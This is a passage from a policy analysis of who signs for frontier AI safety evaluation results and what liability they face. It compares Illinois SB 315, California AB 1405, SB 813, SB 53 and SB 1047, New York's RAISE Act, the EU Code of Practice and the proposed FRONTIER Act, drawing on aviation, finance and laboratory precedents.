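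Resources matter as much as formal authority. A signatory who has the right to examine every transcript but only one assistant to do it has very little power in practice. If she asks in writing for another week or three more biologists and the chief executive refuses, the chief executive should answer for whatever the extra work would have found. Assigning responsibility this way also gives signatories a reason to ask for the resources they need.

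A signatory with the power to delay a project may still not check carefully whether to use it. Abarca had been instrumental in postponing TSB's migration from November 2017, so he evidently could delay it when he saw a reason to. In April 2018 he didn't look hard enough to find one. A regulator that wants to know whether a signatory has real power could ask when they last refused or delayed something. A signatory who never has may work with excellent testers, but the regulator should find out whether that is why.

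Junior staff need a different protection, since they can't stop a release. Their objections should reach the signatory unedited, and the signatory should reply in writing. If the analyst whose warning was missing had been able to attach a paragraph to the summary, the team leader could have added his reasons for disagreeing, and the signatory could have read both views in about five more minutes. The company would also have to protect the analyst's job, because staff won't use this right if the last person who did was passed over for promotion.

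### Defensive wording

People who fear liability write carefully, and their lawyers make the wording more cautious still. The result could be a signed page that is entirely true but tells a relying party almost nothing. It might read: "Based on information provided to us, which we have not independently verified, and subject to the inherent limitations of testing, we are not aware of any matter suggesting that the model exceeds the threshold."

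A regulator can limit this by prescribing the wording of the main statement, as Congress largely did for financial certificates. Signatories could still add exceptions, but each would have to name a specific fact and its likely effect. An exception such as "The contractor would not let us see its logs, so we can't rule out missing runs" is useful, but "Testing has inherent limitations" is not, because it applies to every test.

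Regulators must then tolerate honest exceptions. If any qualification automatically blocked a release, signatories would be under great pressure to sign clean statements and leave real problems with the evaluation unreported. Regulators would do better to treat a qualified statement as a reason to ask more questions. Some exceptions should stop a release, but a missing log for one minor test probably shouldn't.

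The reasonable-inquiries rule produces its own kind of defensiveness, excessive paperwork. A signatory who expects to defend their conduct later will document everything, including checks that had no real value. A regulator needs some documentation to tell a careful signatory from a careless one, but recording every check leaves less time to read transcripts. If the regulator published a short list of the checks it will look for in advance, signatories would be less tempted to document the rest.

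### Indemnity, insurance and the supply of signatories

Personal liability might also leave no competent person willing to sign. Few people understand both biological weapons and language models well enough to judge these evaluations, and most of them could earn a good living without taking the risk.

Some evidence for this worry comes from British finance. Several firms told the UK government that the individual accountability rules deter foreign candidates, particularly Americans, from senior jobs. The firms had an interest in lighter regulation, and they also blamed slow approvals, delays in background checks and rules that postpone part of executives' pay. Nobody appears to have separated the effect of accountability from that of these other factors. British banks have still been filling these posts for ten years, so the deterrent can't be overwhelming.

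Years of legal bills and uncertainty about their careers probably frighten people more than a fine does. Abarca's fine was £81,620, less than half a percent of the bank's, and someone at his level could presumably afford it. But the regulator didn't issue its notice until April 2023, five years after the migration failed.

A company can take on much of that burden with an indemnity, which is a promise to pay the signatory's legal costs and any damages arising from honest work. It should cover signatories who have left the company and those who refused to sign. Otherwise, a company could punish a difficult signatory by withdrawing protection just when they needed it. The indemnity should not cover lying. In Britain, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules also prohibit a firm from paying a fine that the FCA has imposed on an employee. The same rule seems right for AI, because a penalty paid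 by the company no longer gives the signatory a personal reason to check the result.

Insurance can protect signatories if the company goes bankrupt or refuses to pay. An insurer may also demand better testing before it offers a policy, and, unlike a regulator, it loses money if it demands too little. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they have almost no such records for AI catastrophes. They also exclude risks they don't understand. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly settle insurers' requests about such exclusions, and to require frontier companies that sell to the government to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Until then, a signatory should not assume that an ordinary policy for company officers covers a failed safety evaluation.

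Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbor for outside auditors, which would legally protect those who audit in good faith and follow established best practice. They add that it must not create a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay. In the weak-method case, the safe harbor would protect an auditor who had followed the accepted method, and the victims would get nothing unless the developer remained liable. So the law should give the auditor this protection without changing the developer's liability.

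They also recommend an accreditation program for AI auditors and a supervisory body that could withdraw accreditation. Extending this to individual lead auditors would give regulators a penalty that no employer or insurer could bear for them. Engineers who seal drawings they never supervised already risk losing their licenses. A one- or two-year ban on signing may be the most suitable penalty for a signatory who was careless but not dishonest, since it is serious enough to matter but not so severe that careful people would refuse the job.

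## What AI laws and bills require to be signed

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. Only the Illinois law requires a named person to sign a certificate of what an audit found, and it sets no penalty for that person if the certificate is false. A bill in Congress would require the broadest certificate so far, but would also shield the organization behind the certificate from most lawsuits.

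### The lead auditor's certificate in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws because it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers," which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

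Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frontier AI frameworks and public reporting. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, explain their methods, and include the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit."

The list of people is useful because it may show whether an audit firm reviewed a biology evaluation without a biologist. But unlike contributing scientists under Good Laboratory Practice, the people on the list don't have to sign for their own parts.

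The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel." This could reveal that an evaluation officer has a title but no power. The law doesn't define empowerment, though, so a lax auditor could check only an organization chart.

The scope of the lead auditor's signature is less clear. The law doesn't define "results" or set a level of assurance. Most of the audit concerns procedure, such as whether the developer followed its own framework. However, the auditor checks compliance with an entire section of the law, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If that section is read literally, an auditor who certifies compliance has to consider whether the developer's published safety claims are true. Auditors may well interpret their job more narrowly, so a lead auditor should state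 on the signed page whether the work covered those claims.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer chooses the redactions but must justify them on permitted grounds, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. If either office asks to see the report, it is entitled only to a redacted version. Yet the law exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one somehow. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so investigators would at least have a copy to seek through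 a court.

A large frontier developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The law sets no penalty for an audit firm or a lead auditor.

Suppose a lead auditor signs without reading the biology work, as QinetiQ's managers did with the Nimrod reports, and wrongly certifies that the developer followed its framework. The developer is still liable for breaking its framework. If it repeated the auditor's conclusion in its public summary, it could argue that it reasonably relied on the auditor in good faith, which is a defense under the law. The Attorney General cannot seek a penalty against the lead auditor under SB 315. SB 315 leaves other laws in force, so the auditor might still face a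 fraud claim or lose a professional license. I think this is the law's main weakness, because the person whose name gives the report its authority faces the least risk under it.

This law has two smaller gaps. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but its fines apply only to large ones, so a company with revenue of $400 million could publish a false result without being fined under it. Its whistleblower rules protect the developer's safety staff but not the auditor's staff, who would be the first to know that a partner had signed something without reading it.

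### California's registry of auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text and earlier drafts.

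The auditor gives the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. The statement is a promise about procedure, whereas the Illinois certificate is about results. The auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation, so a firm may be able to sign in its own name without naming any individual.

Under the required procedure, the auditor must be independent of the company, have competent staff and use widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available." Few such standards exist for frontier models, so an auditor could truthfully sign after fairly thin testing. The best part of the law is its requirement that the signed report describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access, such as being unable to see the contractor's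 logs.

An earlier version would have required "each auditor" to certify that the audit "was completed." That would have been a weaker promise, since a careless audit can also be complete, but more people might have had to sign. The same version would have banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, but lawmakers dropped that ban too. Its removal may matter less than it seems, because the enacted law requires auditors to exercise impartial judgment when they report their findings, and an auditor who lies breaks that rule.

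The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. The agency is more likely to learn of a false statement from a complaint, which any member of the public can submit. Unlike the Illinois law, AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they complain. It sets no fine, but the agency can investigate a complaint, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

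Removal from the registry resembles the ban on signing that engineers face, but it applies to whoever registered. If a firm registered, careful colleagues lose their work along with the careless one, who could perhaps join another registered firm the next month. Licensed accountants, however, can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the agency refers their violations to the California Board of Accountancy. An accountant's own license is therefore at stake, which may not be true for an AI specialist who makes the same mistake.

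California doesn't yet require frontier developers to have an audit. The registry will apply when a developer chooses an audit to check its compliance with California law. An auditor working only on an Illinois audit of a San Francisco company might not need to register.

### Voluntary verifiers under SB 813

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a more select group of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). These are outside assessors that the state has designated as expert in judging AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for such assessments. That description is fair if readers remember that the law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB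 813* (2026).

The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria for designation. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider six grounds for doing so:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
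- poor documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The ground on misrepresentation doesn't include the word "knowingly," so the agency could act against an IVO that misled people through carelessness. The ground on documentation may be the easiest to enforce, because it is easy to show that records are missing.

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to sign the findings of an independent verification organization (IVO). Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, funding and governance, but the report doesn't cover individual models.

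The law matters more in court, where the fact that an audit followed one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that an early version of this provision would have given a developer whose model had been certified a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the injured person showed otherwise.

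The enacted wording is better because the science doesn't yet justify making so much depend on a certificate. An audit report can also be used against the developer. If it lists a gap in the biology testing and the developer releases the model anyway, an injured person's lawyer will want to show the jury that the developer was told about the gap.

### False statements in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model. The summary can go in a system card, and no individual has to sign it.

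The law instead bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

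Both laws, like the one in Illinois, make an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. An honest belief is not enough if the developer had no sound basis for it, so the exception works rather like a reasonable-inquiries rule for companies.

In the invented case of the missing warning, the head of evaluations acted in good faith, because nobody had told her about the analyst's doubts. But the Attorney General could argue that the company acted unreasonably by publishing the claim after its own analyst had found the fault. The company would probably reply that it can't act on every doubt a junior employee raises. A court would have to look at how warnings normally reached the people who approved the claim.

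The exception doesn't specify whose good faith counts. The analyst, the team leader, the head of evaluations and the person who wrote the sentence each knew different things. Even without a personal penalty, a signature would help a court by identifying someone whose beliefs and inquiries it could examine first.

### Named roles in the European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that join, known as signatories, promise to follow the Code, but they don't vouch for any particular test by signing it.

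The Code's chapter on safety and security is more precise than the American laws about who does what inside a company. Developers of the most capable models agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

- Oversight goes to a board committee or a similar body.
- Ownership goes to the managers who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run the core business.
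- Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks the other arrangements and reports to the oversight body.

The company also agrees to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their work. These terms come close to describing a good signatory, but the Code doesn't require any of the four to sign for an evaluation. The company sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model in its own name.

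Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose models for violations that include supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A fine that large gives a board a strong reason to ask its executives for signed statements, whether or not the law requires them.

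### The statement California vetoed

California's SB 1047, which came close to becoming law in 2024, would have required each developer of a covered model to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have covered the harms the model might cause and the chance that the developer's safety protocol would not prevent them.

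The signing officer would also have had to describe how they verified compliance, which materials they reviewed, what testing supported the statement and which outside parties they relied on. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so or lie. No AI law enacted since in California, New York or Illinois requires such a description from a signatory. It would have given regulators a written record, made at the time of signing, of what the signatory's statement was based on. The RAF's investigators lacked such a record after the Nimrod crash.

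An early version of California's SB 1047 would have made a company officer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury penalty with civil penalties in August 2024 after the industry objected. The final bill also required annual audits signed by a lead auditor, in wording that Illinois later adopted. Illinois left out the bill's ban on auditors knowingly making a material misrepresentation, which carried fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

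Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence on whether requiring an officer's signature was a good idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest laws that match what companies already do have passed. Developers already publish system cards, but they generally do not publish an account of what an executive read before approving one.

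### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require two federal signatures. The lead auditor of a yearly compliance audit would provide one, using the Illinois wording. This audit is narrower than the Illinois one because it covers only whether the developer followed its own framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, which should stop a developer from passing the audit by promising very little.

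The other signature is far more ambitious. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed IVO. It would assess whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. At least every six months, the IVO's lead assessment partner would sign a report certifying that:

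- the report is accurate and omits no material information
- the IVO was qualified to do the work
- the IVO has no conflicts of interest
- the assessment followed the regulations

The promise of accuracy resembles the second clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, but without the phrase "based on my knowledge." If a developer hides failed tests from the IVO, the report omits material information and the partner has signed something untrue. The partner also has to call the report "accurate" even though its main conclusion rests on weighing benefits against catastrophe, a judgment that nobody can check against a measurement.

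An IVO could hire a specialist, such as a biology laboratory, for part of the work, and the same rules would bind the laboratory. The IVO would remain fully responsible, including for the certificate. The partner who certifies the work could not divide responsibility with the laboratory the way American financial auditors sometimes do. A regulator would therefore know who is responsible, but a partner who may not be a biologist would have to certify the biology without caveats.

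Under the bill, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the partner then has seven days to sign a further opinion on whether those plans are adequate. If the IVO later decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, perhaps because someone has found a better way to draw out the model's abilities, it has seven days to report that. The IVO therefore has to keep its signed findings up to date, which Illinois does not require.

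### Who pays under the FRONTIER Act

An IVO may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report. One that did would lose its license, but the bill's civil penalties for this part of the system, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers.

An IVO could also lose its license even if it was honest. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is when the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is harsh on an IVO that used the best method available and missed a model's ability that researchers found later. Some IVOs may respond by listing every conceivable weakness in every report.

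A licensed IVO would, however, be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence." If an approved model helped attackers do $2 billion of damage to a power grid and nobody was hurt, the businesses that lost money could not sue the IVO, even if its partner had known the report was false.

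There is a reasonable case for some protection, because one catastrophe could cost far more than any assessor is worth, and few firms might apply for a license without a limit on liability. But the bill protects some who lie, unlike the safe harbor proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which requires good faith. Congress could fix this by ending the immunity for any knowing misrepresentation.

The partner who signs could still face legal liability. The immunity clause mentions IVOs but not the individuals who sign for them, so a court might have to decide whether it covers those individuals. Federal law also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency.

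The FRONTIER Act is more lenient about developers' false statements than the state laws are. It bars developers from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a report on a new model. The ban on false impressions is welcome, and resembles the third clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. But "knowingly" excludes carelessness, so the bill's good-faith exception adds little. In the missing-warning case, California might win a penalty because the company's statement was unreasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could reply that nobody who wrote or approved the report knew it was wrong.

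### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill's main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They first released a discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the bill on July 23, 2026, and referred it to committee.

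The bill had not become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The present Congress ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

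The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that the federal bill's July version was meant to override. Congress could therefore have removed the Illinois signature requirement before any lead auditor had signed. The new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict. The Illinois law also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if state officials find the federal audits and incident reporting at least equivalent.

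CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, and to leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal one. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is a policy proposal without legal force. If Congress did require independent tests, it would still have to decide who signs for the results and what happens to that person if the results are wrong.

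### What existing law can already do

Without waiting for new signature rules, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that covers safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

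The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company didn't intend to mislead. A false claim in a system card might qualify, though a court could doubt that ordinary consumers rely on system cards. Courts have also let the FTC obtain orders against individual executives who took part in a deception or had the authority to control it. So an executive who approves a false safety claim may already face some personal risk without signing anything.

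The power to demand testimony may prove more useful, because the FTC can ask an AI executive what they read before approving a result, much as lawyers questioned the robo-signers. Neither company has been found to have broken the law in this investigation.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because this claim is about the company's conduct, a win for the state could make a developer liable for a badly run evaluation even if every published statement about it was true. No court has ruled on the argument, and a loss for the state would strengthen the case for more specific laws.

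### The signature rules compared

| Law or bill | Who signs | What they vouch for | Who receives it | Who faces a penalty under it if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Lead auditor | The results of a compliance audit | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | The developer, for its own false statements or violations; not the auditor |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | The auditor, which may be a firm | That the audit followed the law's requirements | The audited company | The auditor, through removal from the registry; accountants answer to their licensing board |
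| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Nobody | No signed statement | The state gets yearly reports on the IVO itself | The IVO, which can lose its designation |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | The developer's public statements must not be materially false or misleading | The public; the state gets some reports | Large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and the state | Large developers |
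| EU Code of Practice (in use) | The company, when it joins | That it will follow the Code | The AI Office gets model reports | The company, under the AI Act |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Chief technology officer or above; lead auditor | Compliance, and how the officer verified it; the audit's results | The Attorney General; the developer gets the audit | The developer; also an auditor who knowingly misrepresents |
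| FRONTIER Act audit (pending) | Lead auditor | The results of an audit against the developer's own framework | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | The developer, for its own violations; not the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act assessment (pending) | The IVO's lead partner | That the report is accurate and complete, and the IVO qualified, independent and compliant | The Under Secretary and the developer, simultaneously | The IVO, which can lose its license; lawsuits only for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures |

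## What a regulator needs before relying on a signed result

From 2028, Illinois officials will receive redacted copies of audit reports that a lead auditor has signed. They are unlikely to have the staff to repeat a biology evaluation, so they will have to decide how far to trust the signature. Regulators of chemicals, company accounts, banks and aircraft have faced the same decision for decades. Their experience suggests eight conditions for relying on a signed result:

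- agreed criteria
- a competent and independent signatory
- access to the evidence
- retained records
- a stated scope and expiry
- a duty to correct or withdraw the statement
- inspection
- sanctions that reach whoever misled the regulator

### Delegated approvals and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets large manufacturers choose employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them.

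Under this system, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know this. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

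In 2020, a House committee that had investigated the crashes reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to the committee, several of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the agency never heard about it.

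Those employees were competent and had the evidence, but they were not independent of Boeing, and the FAA knew too little about the software to ask the right questions. The employees' approval was therefore worth little more than Boeing's own opinion.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
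- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.
- A manager who interferes with an employee's work for the FAA can face a civil penalty.

The rule about assumptions is the most useful one for AI. A biology evaluation assumes that performance on a harmless stand-in, such as the RNA task, indicates the real danger. The regulator should itself examine that assumption, because if it is wrong, even an accurate score won't show how dangerous the model is. Developers could be allowed to run and sign for nearly everything else.

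The protection against interference has worked only partly. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of these employees' unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate.

### Agreed criteria

Without agreed criteria, a signatory and a regulator can honestly mean different things by "below the threshold." Outsiders can rely on the result only if the criteria are also public. MLex (2026) reports that critics have faulted the Trump administration for keeping the details of its voluntary AI assessments private.

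In 1981, OECD countries agreed to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratory had followed both Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) and the OECD's test guidelines. The guidelines specify the test itself, such as how many animals to use and what to measure. Several other countries, including India and Brazil, have since joined the system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A country can't reject the data merely because a foreign laboratory produced it, but it still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe.

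The same division would suit AI. Britain and Illinois could accept the same score for a model and disagree about what to do in response.

A regulator could set rules for the parts of an AI evaluation that change slowly, since guidelines that prescribed exact prompts or tools would be out of date within months. It could require developers to give the model at least the resources that the human comparison group had, check the grader against experts, and write down before the test which result would count as crossing the threshold. The AI Security Institute made this last step one of its long-term goals. A developer that skips it can see a worrying score and then decide that the test was uninformative.

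### A competent and independent signatory

New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other companies it supervises to report every April whether they complied with its cybersecurity rules in the previous year. Under section 500.17 of the department's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign the report. The executive has the authority to fix problems, and the security officer should understand them. The equivalent pair at an AI developer would be the chief executive and the head of evaluations.

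However, New York's rule has both people sign the same statement, so each can assume that the other checked it, much as the Nimrod signatories relied on one another. An AI rule should have each person sign for something different.

Both are also insiders. For outside auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction. They want the field to explore alternatives to having the developer pay, which would address the biggest conflict of interest, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled on one.

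Competence is harder to establish because AI auditors have no equivalent of an accountant's license. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, the state's auditor registry, in a letter quoted in a California Assembly committee's analysis. They described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent," with no standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. They had an interest in avoiding audits, and METR's reviews show that they exaggerated, but they were right that a regulator can't yet look up whether the person who signed is qualified. Until it can, it should ask for the signatory's relevant experience and the names of the specialists who did the biology, because a signatory who doesn't understand the biology can only pass on someone else's conclusions.

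### Access to the person who ran the test

A regulator that sees only the signed page can't tell a careful signatory from a careless one. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that independent evaluators should get the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. A regulator needs at least that much access, but Illinois officials will get less.

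Even the full documents omit some of what the test runner knows. American courts have had to decide whether someone else can testify in that person's place. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a laboratory report put a driver's blood alcohol at 0.21, well above the 0.16 threshold for an aggravated offense. The analyst who had signed the report, Curtis Caylor, was on unpaid leave for a reason prosecutors did not disclose. They called a colleague who knew the machine and the laboratory's procedures but had not seen the test. New Mexico's highest court thought this was enough because Caylor had only copied down a number.

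The US Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Besides the number, Caylor had certified that the sample arrived sealed, that its number matched the report, that he followed the procedure and that nothing happened that might have affected the result. His colleague could not know any of this or explain the unpaid leave. The Court mentioned a Colorado laboratory that had produced at least 206 flawed blood-alcohol readings because an analyst used the wrong amounts of a chemical. The best person to ask about such a mistake is the analyst who prepared the samples.

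In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the witness's position was closer to that of a lead auditor. Elizabeth Rast tested suspected drugs but left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, read her records and gave the jury his "independent opinion" of what the items were. The Court ruled that his opinion was useful only if Rast's records were true, so the jury was in effect relying on her, though the defendant could not question her. The Court did not decide whether the right to question witnesses covered her records.

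A lead auditor who reads a laboratory's report and gives an independent opinion on the biology is in much the same position as Longoni. If the laboratory tested the wrong snapshot, the auditor's opinion is wrong too, no matter how expert the auditor is.

Both rulings interpret a right that belongs to criminal defendants, so they don't bind an AI regulator. The dissenters in *Bullcoming* thought that calling the original analyst would often be an empty formality, and a regulator might well agree for routine results. The regulator should have the right to interview anyone who ran an evaluation, but interviewing all of them would be wasteful. It should use this right when a result is close to a threshold, and for a few other results chosen at random. Developers would need contracts that oblige test runners, including outside laboratories, to answer the regulator's questions. When a program ran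 the test, the regulator should question the engineer who set it up.

### Records, and a way to admit failure

A New York company must base its certificate on enough data and documentation to show that it complied. It must keep those records for five years, including a list of the weaknesses it found and what it did about them. The earlier form, NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance*, relied more on the signatory's word. The signatory stated that they had reviewed documents from staff and outside vendors "as necessary," so an executive who judged no review necessary could sign without reading anything.

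Without the records, an inspector can't establish whether a wrong certificate was dishonest, careless or unlucky. An AI developer also needs to keep the model, for the same reason that laboratories keep samples. METR could not rerun OpenAI's research model after the company deactivated it. Storing a dangerous model for five years creates a security risk, so a regulator may want it encrypted, with a procedure for rerunning it under supervision.

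The most original part of the New York rule is that a company may submit a written acknowledgment that it did not comply. The company must identify each section it failed to meet, describe how badly it failed, and give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are finished. The same two people sign it. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that under the old rule a company could not certify compliance if it had found any gap, however minor or quickly fixed. An executive whose company had one small gap therefore had to choose between a false certificate and none. A company can now certify if it "materially complied," and can otherwise submit the acknowledgment.

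An AI regulator should give signers a form on which they can acknowledge where an evaluation departed from its plan. If the only form available reads "the evaluation followed the plan," somebody will eventually sign it for an evaluation that didn't. The option to acknowledge departures doesn't guarantee candor, because a company can still persuade itself that a serious gap was immaterial, but the company can no longer claim that it had no honest alternative.

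### Scope, expiry and correction

When a signed result doesn't state its scope, people tend to broaden it as they repeat it. A finding about one model snapshot, tested without internet access, can end up being repeated as a finding about the product that customers use. The AI Security Institute lists changes after release that might justify new tests, including new tools such as web search, further training for a particular field, and longer inputs. Outsiders can also make an old result obsolete by releasing better agent software or finding a way around the safeguards.

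A statement should therefore lapse when any of these events happens. It also needs a fixed expiry date, because an event can trigger a lapse only if somebody notices it. Without either, the regulator may rely on a result for a model that has changed since testing.

Auditors sometimes have to withdraw a signature. When inspectors find that an audit was inadequate, the firm may have to do more work, tell the company that its accounts need changing, or take steps to stop people from relying on the old report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then. In September, PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms from two earlier reports.

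This gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but 12 months is far too long for AI. If Anthropic kept replacing its best model every ten weeks, it could test five models with a faulty method before the public heard about the fault. A few days would be more reasonable for withdrawing a wrong result, and perhaps a month or two for repairing the method that produced it.

### How governments inspect laboratories

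The United States introduced its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in the 1970s, after federal inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large commercial laboratory, had been inventing data. Regulators had relied on its signed reports for years without visiting it.

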